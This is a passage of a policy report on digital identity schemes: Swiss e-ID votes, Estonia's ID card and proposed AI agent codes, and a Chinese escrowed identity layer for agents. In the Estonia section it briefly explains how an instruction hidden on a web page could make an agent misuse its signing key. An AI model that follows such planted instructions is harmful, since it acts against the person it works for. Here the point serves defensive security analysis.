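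The rulings suggest that a requirement for AI companies to keep logs needs a statute. A letter from a ministry would probably fail in India, as the order to phone companies did. A short law that left access and retention to later regulations could also fail. The Jamaican government asked the court to wait for its regulations, and Justice Batts refused. Legislators who want flexibility because agents change quickly could leave technical formats to a regulator and still put the main limits in the law. If large websites demanded such logs on their own initiative, there might be no law to challenge, whereas India's judges could restrict private use of Aadhaar because an Act had authorised it.

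Tracing an agent that has caused harm would count as a legitimate aim, but the contents of the log would be a problem. India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar largely because an identity check recorded so little about what the person was doing, whereas a full agent log records that activity. If the law also let officials use the logs for statistics or tax checks, the scheme would come close to the tracking that Sykes saw in Jamaica's Act.

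To show that an agent log is necessary, the government would have to explain why a narrower measure would not work, such as requiring logs only for risky actions like large payments, or keeping the principal's name in escrow. Indian judges also considered poor people's need for food when they ruled on Aadhaar. An agent log would mostly protect other people from the principal's agent, so a court would need evidence of how often agents cause harm that nobody can trace without names.

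India's court struck down a five-year archiving period for records far less revealing than an agent's logs. A six-month limit on agent logs would lose evidence of some frauds that people discover late. The Indian exception for disputes would partly solve this, because a provider could keep the relevant part of a log once somebody complained and delete the rest on time. The limit would also have to bind the regulator and anyone else with a copy. Giving principals a chance to object before disclosure would be harder in criminal cases, where a warning could help a suspect destroy evidence.

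Under a rule like Kenya's, the government would have to complete an impact assessment of the log before providers began to collect it. The assessment would have to cover what agents' instructions reveal about people who never agreed to the logging, such as email recipients. Providers already keep some logs for their own purposes, so a government might argue that it was only using existing data. Ngaah rejected a similar argument about fingerprints that officials had already taken.

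## Switzerland: an electronic ID rejected in 2021 and accepted in 2025

Courts decided how much of the Indian, Jamaican and Kenyan schemes could go ahead. In Switzerland, voters decided, because opponents of a new law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. In March 2021 voters rejected an electronic ID (e-ID) that private companies would have issued. In September 2025 they narrowly accepted one that the state issues and people keep on their phones. Few countries have asked the same electorate about two designs within five years, so the votes are a rare test of whether redesigning a scheme can make people accept it. The test is imperfect because the new law changed both who issued the e-ID and what the issuer could see.

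### How each e-ID works

The 2021 vote concerned an Act of the Swiss parliament, the *Bundesgesetz über elektronische Identifizierungsdienste* (2019). A person would have applied for an e-ID through an identity provider, which could be a company, a canton or a commune. The provider would have passed the application to the federal police office, fedpol, which would have checked the applicant's details against government registers and sent the provider her name and date of birth. For more secure versions of the e-ID, fedpol would also have sent her sex, birthplace and nationality, and for the most secure version, her photograph as well.

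The provider would then have handled every login. SocietyByte's *Handling personal data according to the BGEID* (2021) explains that the provider would have known which users logged in to which service and when, but not what they did there. The Act would have required providers to delete these records after six months, store them separately from users' identity data and use them only to run the e-ID.

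Swiss opponents objected to keeping such records for six months, a period India's Supreme Court had considered acceptable for similar records. The digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft, which helped lead the campaign against the law, argued in its *Argumentarium zum E-ID-Referendum* (2021) that a better system would never create such records in one place. It also doubted that the regulator would ever withdraw a dominant provider's licence, since that could disable millions of e-IDs at once.

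Under the 2025 law, fedpol itself issues the e-ID as a verifiable credential. The personal data stays in an app on the user's phone, according to the yes campaign's *Argumentarium*. The 2023 draft from the Federal Council (Bundesrat), Switzerland's government, had listed data minimisation and decentralised storage among its principles. A website that receives the credential checks fedpol's digital signature with a public key that anyone can download, so it doesn't have to ask fedpol about the user. To check whether fedpol has cancelled the credential, the website can download a list that covers many people.

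The Federal Council's *e-ID Act* summary mentions proof of age as one use of the e-ID. A woman could use it, for example, to prove her age when joining an adults-only online forum about alcohol addiction.

With the company-issued e-ID, the forum would have sent her to her identity provider, where she would have logged in and agreed to share her data. The provider would then have sent the data to the forum and recorded the visit. The Act let providers pass on only the data a service needed, but its list of data included date of birth and no separate "over 18" entry, so the forum would probably have received her date of birth. The provider would not have seen her posts, but it could have inferred a good deal about her from the forum's name alone.

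With the state-issued e-ID, the forum sends her phone a request for proof that she is over 18. The app shows her the request, and if she agrees, the phone sends only that proof, signed by fedpol. The forum checks the signature itself.

| | Company-issued e-ID (2021) | State-issued e-ID (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | Her date of birth, and perhaps her name | That she is over 18, and a signature that it might recognise later |
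| The identity provider | Her name, the forum's name and the time | There is no separate provider |
| fedpol | That she has an e-ID, but not where she uses it | That she has an e-ID, but not where she uses it |

fedpol's position barely changes. The new design removes the company that would have stood between the woman and the forum, and with it the only record that listed everywhere she had used her e-ID.

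### What a repeated signature gives away

A credential on a phone can still make a person's visits linkable. In a common design, the issuer scrambles each item in the credential, such as "name" or "over 18", together with a random number, and signs the list of scrambled values. When the woman proves her age, her phone sends the signed list along with the "over 18" item and its random number. The forum repeats the scrambling and checks that the result is on the list, without seeing her other details.

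But the list and the signature are the same every time, so the forum can recognise her if she rejoins under another username. If she also uses the credential to take out a phone contract, which requires her name, the phone company and the forum could compare signatures and attach her name to her posts. Her phone usually also has a secret key, which it uses to prove that nobody has copied the credential, and the matching public key is just as easy to recognise.

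The simplest remedy is to issue credentials in batches. The issuer gives the phone perhaps 20 versions of the credential, each with different random numbers, a different key and a different signature. The phone uses each version once and then fetches more. Two websites can no longer tell that they dealt with the same person, provided that other details, such as the exact time of issue or the entry on the cancellation list, also differ or are too coarse to identify her. The issuer could still work out who she was if it kept copies of the signatures and obtained the forum's records. It can also tell roughly how often she uses her e-ID from how quickly she needs a new batch.

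Newer cryptography can prevent the issuer from matching her too. With a signature scheme such as BBS, the phone computes a new mathematical proof each time (a zero-knowledge proof) that it holds a valid signature on a credential for somebody over 18, without revealing the signature. Each proof looks different, so the issuer cannot connect it to a particular credential. The secure chips in phones generally handle older kinds of signature, so designers need new hardware or more complicated proofs. Cryptography cannot protect the woman if she signs her posts, pays by card or always connects from the same internet address.

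AI agents would strain the batch method, because an agent might visit hundreds of sites in a day. Full unlinkability would also stop a site from recognising an agent it had already banned, and spotting banned agents is one of the main reasons for wanting agent identifiers. A compromise is to apply the rule in section 47 of Australia's Digital ID Act, so that each site gets its own lasting identifier for the agent.

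### Who changed sides

In 2021, 64.4% of Swiss voters rejected the electronic ID law, on a turnout of 51.3% (Frick 2022, *Mangelndes Vertrauen in private Lösung bringt die E-ID zum Absturz*). No canton accepted it, and support ranged from 29.3% in Basel-Stadt to 44.2% in Ticino.

In 2025 the yes side won with 50.4% of the vote on a turnout of 49.6%. The final count was 1,384,586 to 1,363,362, a margin of 21,224 votes (Bundesrat, 2026). Only eight of the 26 cantons had a yes majority, but an ordinary law needs a majority of voters, not of cantons. Basel-Stadt, where opposition was strongest in 2021, had the second-highest support at 56.8%, just behind Vaud. Support in Ticino rose by only seven percentage points from 2021.

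The polling institute gfs.bern surveys more than 3,000 people after each national vote. The table compares yes shares from the institute's *VOX-Analyse März 2021* and *VOX-Analyse September 2025*.

| Group | Yes in 2021 | Yes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Green supporters | 14% | 67% |
| Social Democrat supporters | 18% | 69% |
| Green Liberal supporters | 43% | 79% |
| FDP (centre-right liberal) supporters | 50% | 62% |
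| Centre party supporters | 49% | 53% |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP) supporters | 46% | 24% |
| University graduates | 32% | 67% |
| People with an apprenticeship | 38% | 38% |
| Aged 30–39 | 29% | 59% |
| Aged 70 or over | 34% | 40% |

Each survey had different respondents, and the figures for the smaller parties have a margin of error of around eight points, but the biggest shifts are far too large to be sampling error.

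The Social Democrats and Greens had tried in parliament to reserve the e-ID for the state. When they lost, they supported the referendum. Three days after the 2021 vote, according to an official explanatory report (*Erläuternder Bericht*), all the parliamentary groups submitted identical motions for a trustworthy state e-ID. The left backed the new law in 2025. The right-wing SVP, which had recommended a yes in 2021, was the only large party that did not recommend one in 2025. The Pirate Party and the Federal Democratic Union, a small conservative Christian party, opposed both laws, and in 2025 they helped collect the 55,344 signatures that forced the vote.

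### Did the redesign win the vote?

The reasons people gave for voting no in 2021 match what the government later changed. Among no voters, 31% first mentioned data security or data protection, and 30% the role of the state. Of all voters, 68% agreed that the authorities should issue the e-ID, as did 54% of those who had voted yes. In 2025 the most popular argument for the law was that a state solution was better than depending on technology companies, and 67% of those who voted no also agreed with it.

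Differences in who voted help to explain why the 2025 margin was so thin, but not why the yes side won. Overall turnout was similar in both votes, and those who voted in 2025 were probably less favourable to the e-ID than usual. A property tax vote on the same day brought out 64% of homeowners but only 39% of tenants. According to press reports cited in fög's *Abstimmungsmonitor* (2025), a media study, the homeowners' association spent more than 7 million francs on that vote. In Swissinfo's *E-ID vote*, the political scientist Lukas Golder of gfs.bern describes unusually strong mobilisation in the countryside, which mostly rejected the e-ID.

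The surveys suggest that Swiss voters had become less comfortable with digitalisation by 2025, so growing comfort with digital services is unlikely to explain the change in the vote. In the raw samples, the share of voters who thought digitalisation made life easier fell from about 36% to 30%, and the share who thought it brought social problems rose from 24% to 31%. Among voters who thought it brought social problems, 15% voted yes in both years, while support among those who thought it made life easier rose from 56% to 85%.

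Party recommendations probably mattered more. Left-wing voters may have followed their parties without studying how the credential worked. But those parties had demanded state issuance before the 2021 vote and changed sides once they got it, so the effect of their recommendations was partly due to the redesign. Voters also don't always follow recommendations. In 2021, only about half the supporters of the SVP, the FDP and the Centre voted yes as their parties advised.

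The redesign won the vote, but probably more because the state would issue the e-ID than because of the technical protections. Yes voters in 2025 mostly said that the e-ID was practical or that Switzerland needed to move forward digitally, and 7% gave its voluntary nature as their main reason. Among no voters, 30% still cited data protection first, and another 11% mentioned hackers or data theft. Removing the record of where people used their e-ID evidently did not reassure these voters, although it may have mattered to the digital rights groups that led the opposition in 2021.

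State issuance also lost the scheme some support. In 2021 the result depended heavily on trust in companies, and only 17% of those who distrusted private providers voted yes. In 2025 it depended on trust in public bodies. 79% of people who strongly trusted the federal data protection commissioner voted yes, compared with 16% of those with little trust in the commissioner. The new scheme answered the left's objection to companies, but people who distrusted the state liked it even less than the old one. This probably explains part of the SVP's swing, though the party's change of position must have contributed.

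Voters on both sides worried that the e-ID would become compulsory in practice. The new e-ID is voluntary and free, but 61% of voters, including almost half of those who voted yes, agreed that it would lead public offices to cut offline services and leave some people at a disadvantage. The 2019 Act would have required only services using the lowest security level to offer access without an e-ID, and the government could have made exceptions even for those.

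gfs.bern's *2. SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 28 September 2025* (2025) had pointed to a stable majority for the law, so the near-tie surprised officials as well as campaigners. Slides from the Federal Chancellery, Bundeskanzlei's *Nach der Abstimmung, was jetzt?* (2025), described the results as worrying. They asked whether such laws were right in substance, and how politicians and the public could end up so far apart.

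### Waiting for the launch

The Federal Democratic Union asked the Bundesgericht, Switzerland's highest court, to annul the vote and have it repeated. The government confirmed the result on 30 April 2026, after the court had dealt with the complaints.

Two months later, Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026) reported that the e-ID would not arrive that year. According to Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026), the justice office wanted more security measures because of new developments in AI, and had not set a new date.

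SRF's *Soll man für die E-ID schon bald ins Passbüro gehen können?* reports that some politicians responded by asking that passport offices issue the e-ID. That would help if the difficulty lay in checking applicants' faces online, since AI can generate convincing video of a person. In October, Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026) reported on a proposal to introduce a simpler version first.

The justice office has advertised a contract worth up to 11.8 million francs over five years to publicise the e-ID's launch. Vogt (2026), in *Vogt am Freitag*, asks whether the money would be better spent elsewhere while the e-ID is unfinished. The advertising agency would start work in June 2027, which suggests officials do not expect a full launch before then.

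The delay has also shown that some former opponents now want an e-ID. In September 2026, Digitale Gesellschaft, which had helped defeat the company-issued e-ID, published *Jetzt E-ID sicher einführen statt weiter warten* ("Introduce the e-ID safely now instead of waiting any longer").

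## Estonia: a trusted identity card and a disputed code for AI agents

Unlike the Swiss, who could reject a voluntary electronic ID, Estonians never voted on their identity card, which is mandatory for residents aged 15 or over. The card has nevertheless met little resistance since its introduction in 2002. In June 2026 the Estonian government announced that it would build on this trust by creating identities for AI agents, and by November it had approved a bill. Some of the sharpest criticism of the bill came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state.

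### A compulsory card that people found useful

Estonia introduced the card at a convenient time. It had regained independence in 1991, and many of the ten-year passports it issued soon afterwards were about to expire, so people needed a new document anyway. Once Estonia joined the European Union in 2004, they could also use the card to travel within it. Older residents had grown up with the Soviet internal passport, so they were used to being required to hold an identity document. By late 2006 officials had issued a million cards in a country of about 1.3 million people.

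The card's chip holds two secret keys, each with its own PIN. The cardholder uses one to log in to websites and the other to sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. At login, the website sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the website checks the signature against the cardholder's public certificate. The secret keys are supposed to stay on the chip, so a thief needs both the card and the PIN.

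Every resident also has an 11-digit personal code, which contains their date of birth and sex. The code isn't secret, and knowing it doesn't let anyone log in as that resident. Estonia thus avoided the American mistake of using one number both to find a person's file and to prove who they are.

Few people used the chip at first. They could already file their taxes online through their bank, and use of the card grew as more services accepted it. Passengers in Tallinn could use it as a bus ticket from 2004, and patients have collected prescriptions with it since 2010. According to official figures from the late 2010s, coverage was about 98%, and about two-thirds of cardholders regularly used the card electronically. Banks and phone companies also helped develop two alternatives that work on a phone, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

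How much Estonians use the card's chip is better evidence of trust than how many have the card, because using the chip is often optional. Voters can always use paper, yet the share of votes cast online rose from about 2% in the 2005 local elections to just over half in the 2023 parliamentary election. Convenience explains some of this, but people who thought the state would misuse their electronic identity would be unlikely to vote with it.

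### Separate registers and one number

The Estonian state keeps its records about each person in separate databases. The population register holds names and addresses, for instance, while the health system and the tax authority keep their own records. Since December 2001 these bodies have exchanged data through X-Road, which Estonians call X-tee.

Suppose a mother applies for a benefit and the agency needs her child's details. The agency's server uses X-Road, Estonia's data exchange system, to send a signed and encrypted request directly to the population register's server, which checks that the agency has permission to request the information before returning it. Both sides keep a signed and time-stamped record of the exchange. X-Road's central operator keeps the list of members but does not see the contents of the messages. The system carries well over a billion requests a year, many of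 them between computers with no official involved.

This arrangement avoids the main danger that critics saw in Britain's National Identity Register, because an intruder who gets into one database does not get into the rest. It also saves people from submitting the same information repeatedly, since the law bars agencies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data.

Estonia's protection against linking records is weaker than it may look, because agencies file people under the same personal code and anyone with two sets of records can easily join them. In India, Justice Chandrachud objected to Aadhaar partly because a shared number links databases like this. Estonia relies on legal limits, permissions and access logs to prevent misuse, and a government could combine more data by changing the law and the permissions, without redesigning X-Road.

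### The data tracker and its gaps

Estonians can check some of these access records themselves. The health portal shows patients who has opened their files, and since about 2017 a data tracker on the state portal has shown people which organisations have looked up their details in other databases. Anyone who finds a request they cannot explain can ask the organisation about it or complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate, which has fined police officers and health workers for looking people up without a work reason.

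In Britain, a similar record of checks became one of the main objections to the identity register. Part of the difference is that Estonians can sign in and see their records, while British cardholders would have had to make a formal request. Estonia also keeps the records with the bodies that hold the data, but the records can still reveal as much as the British log would have.

The tracker has covered only databases whose owners have connected to it. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs asked for opinions on making connection compulsory. Statistikaamet's *Arvamus avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsuse osas* (2025), the reply from Estonia's statistics office, repeats positions the office had taken on earlier tracker initiatives, so agencies had been discussing the tracker's reach for some time without settling it.

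People without an Estonian personal code and an electronic ID cannot sign in to see who has looked at their data. *Märkused avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2026), comments from the interior ministry's IT centre (Siseministeeriumi infotehnoloogia- ja arenduskeskus), points out that the plan, by its own account, does not solve this. The gap matters most for foreigners, whose details can end up in Estonian databases through a visit, a business or a border check.

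The tracker cannot be why Estonians first accepted the card, since it arrived about 15 years after the card did. It probably helps keep their trust, because they can catch an official who looks at their data without good reason, rather than wait for a journalist or an auditor. But it shows only that an organisation asked for data, and a person still has to judge whether the reason was good.

Estonia's digital state has also had critics and scandals. In 2021 an intruder downloaded more than 280,000 identity document photographs through a flaw in a state service. In 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws and officials respect people's rights, questioned the legal basis for police cameras that recorded number plates, and the police suspended their use. The Conservative People's Party has opposed online voting for years and unsuccessfully challenged the 2023 election results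 in court.

Some politicians think the state is too cautious with its data. In a discussion published in Riigikogu Toimetised (2026), the parliament's journal, Andrei Korobeinik agreed that the purposes and rules of data collection could be clearer. He also said that private companies face quite harsh penalties while the state hopes for gentler treatment. But he worried more that companies had too few chances to build alternative services on data the state had collected. Few British or Swiss critics of digital identity would share that worry, and it suggests how far the Estonian debate takes the digital state for granted.

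### The chip flaw of 2017

On 30 August 2017 an international group of researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority about a flaw in the chips of some 750,000 identity cards, more than half of those in use. Each chip generated a pair of keys by multiplying two large secret prime numbers. The product became part of the public key, and nobody should have been able to work out the primes from it. But the chips used a shortcut that produced primes with a pattern. The researchers estimated that an attacker could therefore recover one cardholder's secret key with roughly $20,000 to $40,000 of computing time. The attacker could then log in and sign documents as the cardholder without the card or PIN.

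The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, told the public about the flaw on 5 September, before a complete fix existed. Officials closed the public certificate directory to make it harder for attackers to collect keys. They let online voting go ahead in the October local elections, then suspended the certificates of affected cards in early November. The cards still worked as physical identity documents. To use them online again, people had to update them over the internet or at an office, which led to queues and overloaded servers.

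Nobody found evidence that an attacker had used the flaw. In the October elections, nearly a third of votes were cast online, up from about a fifth four years earlier, although voters had known about the flaw for weeks. This suggests that announcing a serious weakness did not deter many people from voting online. It doesn't prove that openness increased trust, since online voting was already growing and some people voted with Mobile-ID, which the flaw did not affect.

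The government deserves some credit for speaking early, but it had little choice, because the researchers planned to publish their work that autumn. Doctors, officials and companies needed the card every day, so the government could not abandon it and had to repair it in public.

Arnis Parsovs, a security researcher at the University of Tartu, later found another problem with the cards. He showed that the manufacturer had broken the rules by creating some keys outside the chip, where someone could have copied them. The state sued the manufacturer over the cards' defects and reached a settlement. The Estonian public's trust has survived some serious failures, but it rests partly on specialists finding faults and officials acting on them. Specialists were also the first to object to the code for AI agents.

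### The June announcement

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to create "AI ID codes" from Eesti.ai, an advisory board he had set up. An agent that files a tax return for someone may need to log in as that person, which gives it access to everything the person can see and do. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, says the aim is to let people use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity.

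According to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an agent could act for a person, company or organisation with limited powers that others could verify. It might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document or draw up a payment, or it might have a spending limit. Michal said it had to be clear who was acting for whom, with what rights, and who was responsible. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) also reported a promise that companies could automate work without giving an agent all their data.

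This was a stronger case than most governments have made for identifying agents, because it started from a benefit to the user. An agent with narrow powers can do less damage if it makes a mistake or a malicious web page tricks it. Narrow powers would also protect privacy, since an agent that can read only the user's tax records cannot leak her medical ones. These benefits don't require the public to be able to trace an agent, although tracing becomes easier once somebody has to record who gave the agent its powers.

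Michal based the plan on Estonia's record with digital identity, digital signatures and X-Road. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted Estonia to act quickly and be the first country to create official digital identities for agents. Speed mattered more to the country's reputation than to users, since the identity card took years to become useful and would have been no worse if another country had issued one first.

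### A draft with 12 days for comment

The economy and industry minister, Liina Vahtras, took the idea forward. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) notes that she had previously run e-Residency, a programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Her draft would let people register an "agent code" for software acting on their behalf. It would amend the Public Information Act, which the justice ministry was already planning to amend to extend the data tracker.

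The ministry allowed 12 days for comments. By 19 October the draft had drawn criticism from practitioners, state agencies and lawyers, according to *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026), a report in Äripäev, Estonia's main business newspaper. The other ministries had chosen to stay silent until the last moment.

Cybernetica sent 11 pages of objections. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the public broadcaster ERR, reports that the company's main complaints were that the draft was incomplete and contradictory, that the ministry had not prepared it properly, and that adopting it as it stood could be dangerous. Cybernetica advised ministries not to approve it in that form. The company has a commercial interest in strong authentication, but it also helped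 to create X-Road and developed technology behind Smart-ID, so it knows these systems well.

No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which supports the government and the prime minister. The ministries' silence is hard to interpret, because 12 days may have been too short for them to examine a law that affected many public services. But the government was asking the ministries to trust that the law's details would work, and none was ready to endorse those details in time.

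By late October the government had narrowed the plan. The first version would have let people and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. The new version would let only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government would see how this worked before going further. The change makes the first stage easier to manage but leaves out companies, which have some of the clearest uses for agents, such as filing routine reports and tax declarations.

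The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, less than five months after the June announcement. Supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The critics' charge is understandable because the government had talked so much about being first, but it is incomplete. People are giving agents access to their accounts, and if the government waited, their only alternative would be not to use an agent.

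Even with cabinet approval, the code cannot be created until the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passes the bill, normally after three readings. The next parliamentary election is due in March 2027, and bills that have not passed lapse when the outgoing parliament's term ends. The agent code has no users yet, and changes of leadership ended both of Britain's schemes before they had many users.

### What the code would do in a transaction

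On the day the cabinet approved the bill, Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026) listed the bill's purposes as showing whether a person or an agent is acting, and ensuring that an agent's actions are secure, verifiable and traceable to a particular person. The code would fairly directly distinguish agents from people and make an agent's actions traceable, but security is harder to ensure.

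If a man asked his agent to apply for a building permit, the agent would give its code to the permit office's website, so the office would know it was dealing with software. A shared register would link the code to the man, and authorities could check whom the agent was acting for. The office would still need answers to several other questions before granting a permit.

| What the permit office needs to know | What the code provides by itself | What else would be necessary |
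|---|---|---|
| Is a person or an agent applying? | An answer, if the agent presents its code | A way to detect agents that log in as their users |
| Whose agent is it supposed to be? | The name in the register | Correct and current register entries |
| Is this really the registered agent? | No proof | A secret key or similar means of authentication |
| May it read his property records and submit the form? | No proof | A list of its permissions that the office can check |
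| Has he approved the final application? | No proof | His signature, or a valid way to delegate signing |

The main technical objection concerns the third question. According to Daily Baltic, Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that entering an agent in a register does nothing to secure it. The agent would also have to prove its identity and sign documents about as safely as people do with their cards or phones. If people gave broad authority to an agent with weaker protection, he warned, the code could lower the security of the whole system.

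His argument is based on how the card works. A visitor to an Estonian website must prove control of the card's secret key, not just give a personal code. An agent's code without a key would be like a personal code without a card, so an impostor who learned it could claim to be the agent. The office would look up the code, find a real person's name and might trust the impostor more than it would trust an unregistered program.

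Giving the agent a key would solve only part of this. The card's owner carries its keys on a chip, but an agent usually runs on a company's servers and may act when its principal is not there to enter a PIN. Someone would have to store the agent's key on those servers and let the agent use it without a PIN each time. An attacker might then be able to misuse the key without stealing it, by hiding an instruction on a web page that causes the agent to send the wrong form. The office would receive a properly authenticated request that the man did not want.

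Signing raises a legal problem too. EU law requires an advanced electronic signature to use data that the signatory can control alone. If an agent could freely sign with the man's key, it would be hard to say that he had sole control over it. The simplest solution is for the agent to prepare the application and for him to sign it on his phone. This keeps the present level of security, but he would have to read what he was signing, and he would be more tempted to approve forms without reading them as the agent prepared more of them.

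Vahtras replied to the critics that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This clears up one misunderstanding, since an agent with a code would not become a legal person and its principal would remain responsible for it. But Vahtras was promising less than the June announcement, which had described official digital identities with limited powers. The reply also does not answer Ansper's point, because a label can distinguish an honest agent from its owner without proving that the label is genuine.

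There is still a reasonable case for starting with a label. Vahtras pointed out that people are already giving agents their credit card details, and a legal way to declare an agent would give services something to build on. The government could add keys and permissions later. The identity card also started with few uses, but it had a secure chip from the first day, so services could rely on it as soon as they accepted it. With the agent code, the state would register agents before services had a dependable way to check them.

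The Estonian Information System Authority is doing some of the missing work in a separate €1 million project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, running from May 2026 to April 2028. The project is studying how a public service can establish whom an agent represents and what it may do. It separates permission to read information, permission to act, and approval or signature, on the principle that one should not automatically imply another. It treats the government's AI identity initiative as the user's side of the same problem, where a person grants authority, and its own work as the service's side, where the service checks that authority.

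That division makes sense, but if the Riigikogu passes the bill soon, people could have codes long before the project finishes testing how services should verify an agent's authority. In *Estonia's Code for AI*, Teige (2026) calls who authorised an action the harder question. Estonia already has part of an answer in Pääsuke, a system services use to check whether one person may represent another. Extending it to agents might bring people more of the benefits described in the June announcement than a register of codes would.

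The code also affects privacy, though less in Estonia than it would elsewhere. A person with one agent would use the same code for every task, so services could link her actions. Public services would learn little from this because they already use the personal code, but a shop or online forum that doesn't know her personal code could learn much more. Using a separate code for each private service, as in the Australian model, would prevent this linking, and the register could still connect the codes when an investigator had grounds to ask.

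### Why specialists objected first

The agent code has not led to anything like Britain's petition against digital ID, partly because registration would be voluntary. A person who dislikes the code can decline it and keep doing her own paperwork, and nobody has yet lost access to a service for lack of one. The plan would also give the state little new information about people. Estonians have lived with personal codes for decades, and a register entry would add that someone uses an agent, but not necessarily what the agent does. The relationship between citizens and the state is different in China, which has a state identity layer for agents, so the calm in Estonia is weak evidence of how people there would see such a code.

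The consultation also favoured specialists. Few members of the public read a draft law on the Public Information Act within 12 days, while technology companies, law firms and state agencies have staff who may do so as part of their job. The specialists' objections also concerned problems that outsiders would not easily notice. Most people can imagine an official reading their records, but they have less reason to think about how a website verifies an agent until a criminal exploits a weakness.

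Engineers and agencies have more to lose if the code fails. They would have to connect services to the register, decide what an agent may do and explain what went wrong after a fraud. They also understand that people do not carefully distinguish one state identity system from another. If criminals used badly protected agent codes to empty bank accounts or file false applications, people could lose trust in the card too, even if its own keys remained safe.

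The public's silence is therefore weak evidence that the code has legitimacy. In Britain and Australia, many people liked the idea of an identity scheme until they saw a specific plan and what it would require of them. Estonians have better reasons than most to trust a new state identifier, but those reasons come from a card that works and from officials who admitted when it failed. They may start to care about the code only when it affects them directly, for instance if a bank accepted instructions only from registered agents, or if the tax authority began to ask what those agents had bought.

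## China: a state identity layer for AI agents

Estonia's agent code would link each agent to a named person in one shared register. A Chinese design splits that link between two government bodies, so neither can identify an agent's principal on its own. This is a form of identity escrow, because an authority that obtains both halves can still identify the principal.

Most of what outsiders know about the design comes from *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a July 2026 paper by the people who built it. The lead author, Yifan He, runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for state bodies involved in the system. Outsiders cannot test the system, and the paper contains no results because the system had not launched. But the builders concede more than governments usually do about their identity schemes,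 and many of the objections below come from them.

### How an agent gets its credentials

Suppose a man who sells second-hand phones wants an agent to post his listings and deal with buyers.

1. He opens an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends him to the online identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies who he is, partly by scanning his face.
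2. The ministry confirms to the Center that he is a real person and gives it a reference number, but not his name. Any other organisation that checked him would get a different number, much as Australia's Digital ID Act requires.
3. He installs the Center's connector software on his own computer and links his agent to it. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the secret one. The Center registers the public key and issues a verifiable credential, which shows that the agent has a verified principal. The credential contains neither his name nor the reference number.
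4. CNNIC, the registry that runs China's .cn domain, gives the agent a public name that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to produce a new signed proof. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

He has to scan his face only once, however many agents he adds. A company goes through the state's register of organisations instead.

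The ministry can now match the reference number to a name but doesn't know about the agent, while the Center can match the agent's public name to the reference number but doesn't know who the man is. The builders call this split-knowledge binding, a term borrowed from cryptography, where "split knowledge" means dividing a secret key so that nobody holds all of it. Here, only the two organisations' rules stop them from combining what they know.

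The split helps protect people from companies and thieves. The marketplace where the man sells his phones has no name to leak or sell, and someone who copied either government database would get only half of the link. Theft is a real risk. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people.

### From a fraud to a name

Suppose the man's agent takes deposits for 40 phones that he never sends. A buyer knows the agent's public name, but neither she nor the marketplace can find out who is behind it. She has to complain to the authorities, who can trace him in three steps.

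First, they get the marketplace's records, where the signed proofs show which agent posted the listings and took the deposits. They then order the Center to hand over that agent's reference number. Finally, they take the number to the ministry, which returns the man's name. Nobody notifies him. The Center never learns his name, and the ministry never learns which agent the request concerned.

The trace may still lead to the wrong person. A criminal could pay a student for a face scan and then link any number of agents to the student's identity. The builders expect a market for such identities to appear, as it has wherever people must register under their real names. Sub-agents can also share their parent's keys, and then the proof does not show which one acted. If an agent causes harm outside a signed call, investigators need ordinary evidence.

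The marketplace cannot ban the man permanently, because he can return with a new agent that it doesn't recognise. The Center can cut off all his agents at once by revoking their credentials. Services would then reject the agents at the next checked call. The Center may do this only when an authorised government agency makes a formal request, but the builders had not settled which agencies qualify or how a principal could appeal.

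### Attribution after the fact

The builders defend this arrangement by arguing that accountability has legal force only if a harmful action can be reliably traced to a specific legal person. Operators can also monitor agents continuously, give them public reputations, or restrict what they can do. These measures are useful, but without that link, a victim who watched every step of a fraud would still have nobody to sue, and no set of restrictions will stop every fraud.

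This is convincing for a lawsuit, which needs a defendant, but victims have other ways to get their money back. A marketplace that held the deposits until the phones arrived could refund the buyers without knowing the seller's name. Escrow also makes reputation less useful, as the builders admit, because a dishonest principal can start again under a new agent. Even if victims do need a way to learn the seller's name, a bank or an insurer, rather than the state, could hold it and release it on a court order.

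### How finely to record

The builders use "accountability surface" to mean the actions that leave a retained, verified record tied to an agent. A designer can choose how large to make this surface.

| When the agent must prove itself | What the record can show | What a service can link |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | Nothing through the identity system |
| Once per session | That the agent connected | Its visits over time |
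| At every call | That the agent ran a particular search or placed a particular order | Its searches and orders over time |
| In every message | That the agent sent those exact words | Its messages too, each with a signature |

The Chinese system records calls at services that require accountability. Agents can also sign individual messages, but the builders had not confirmed whether they would do so routinely.

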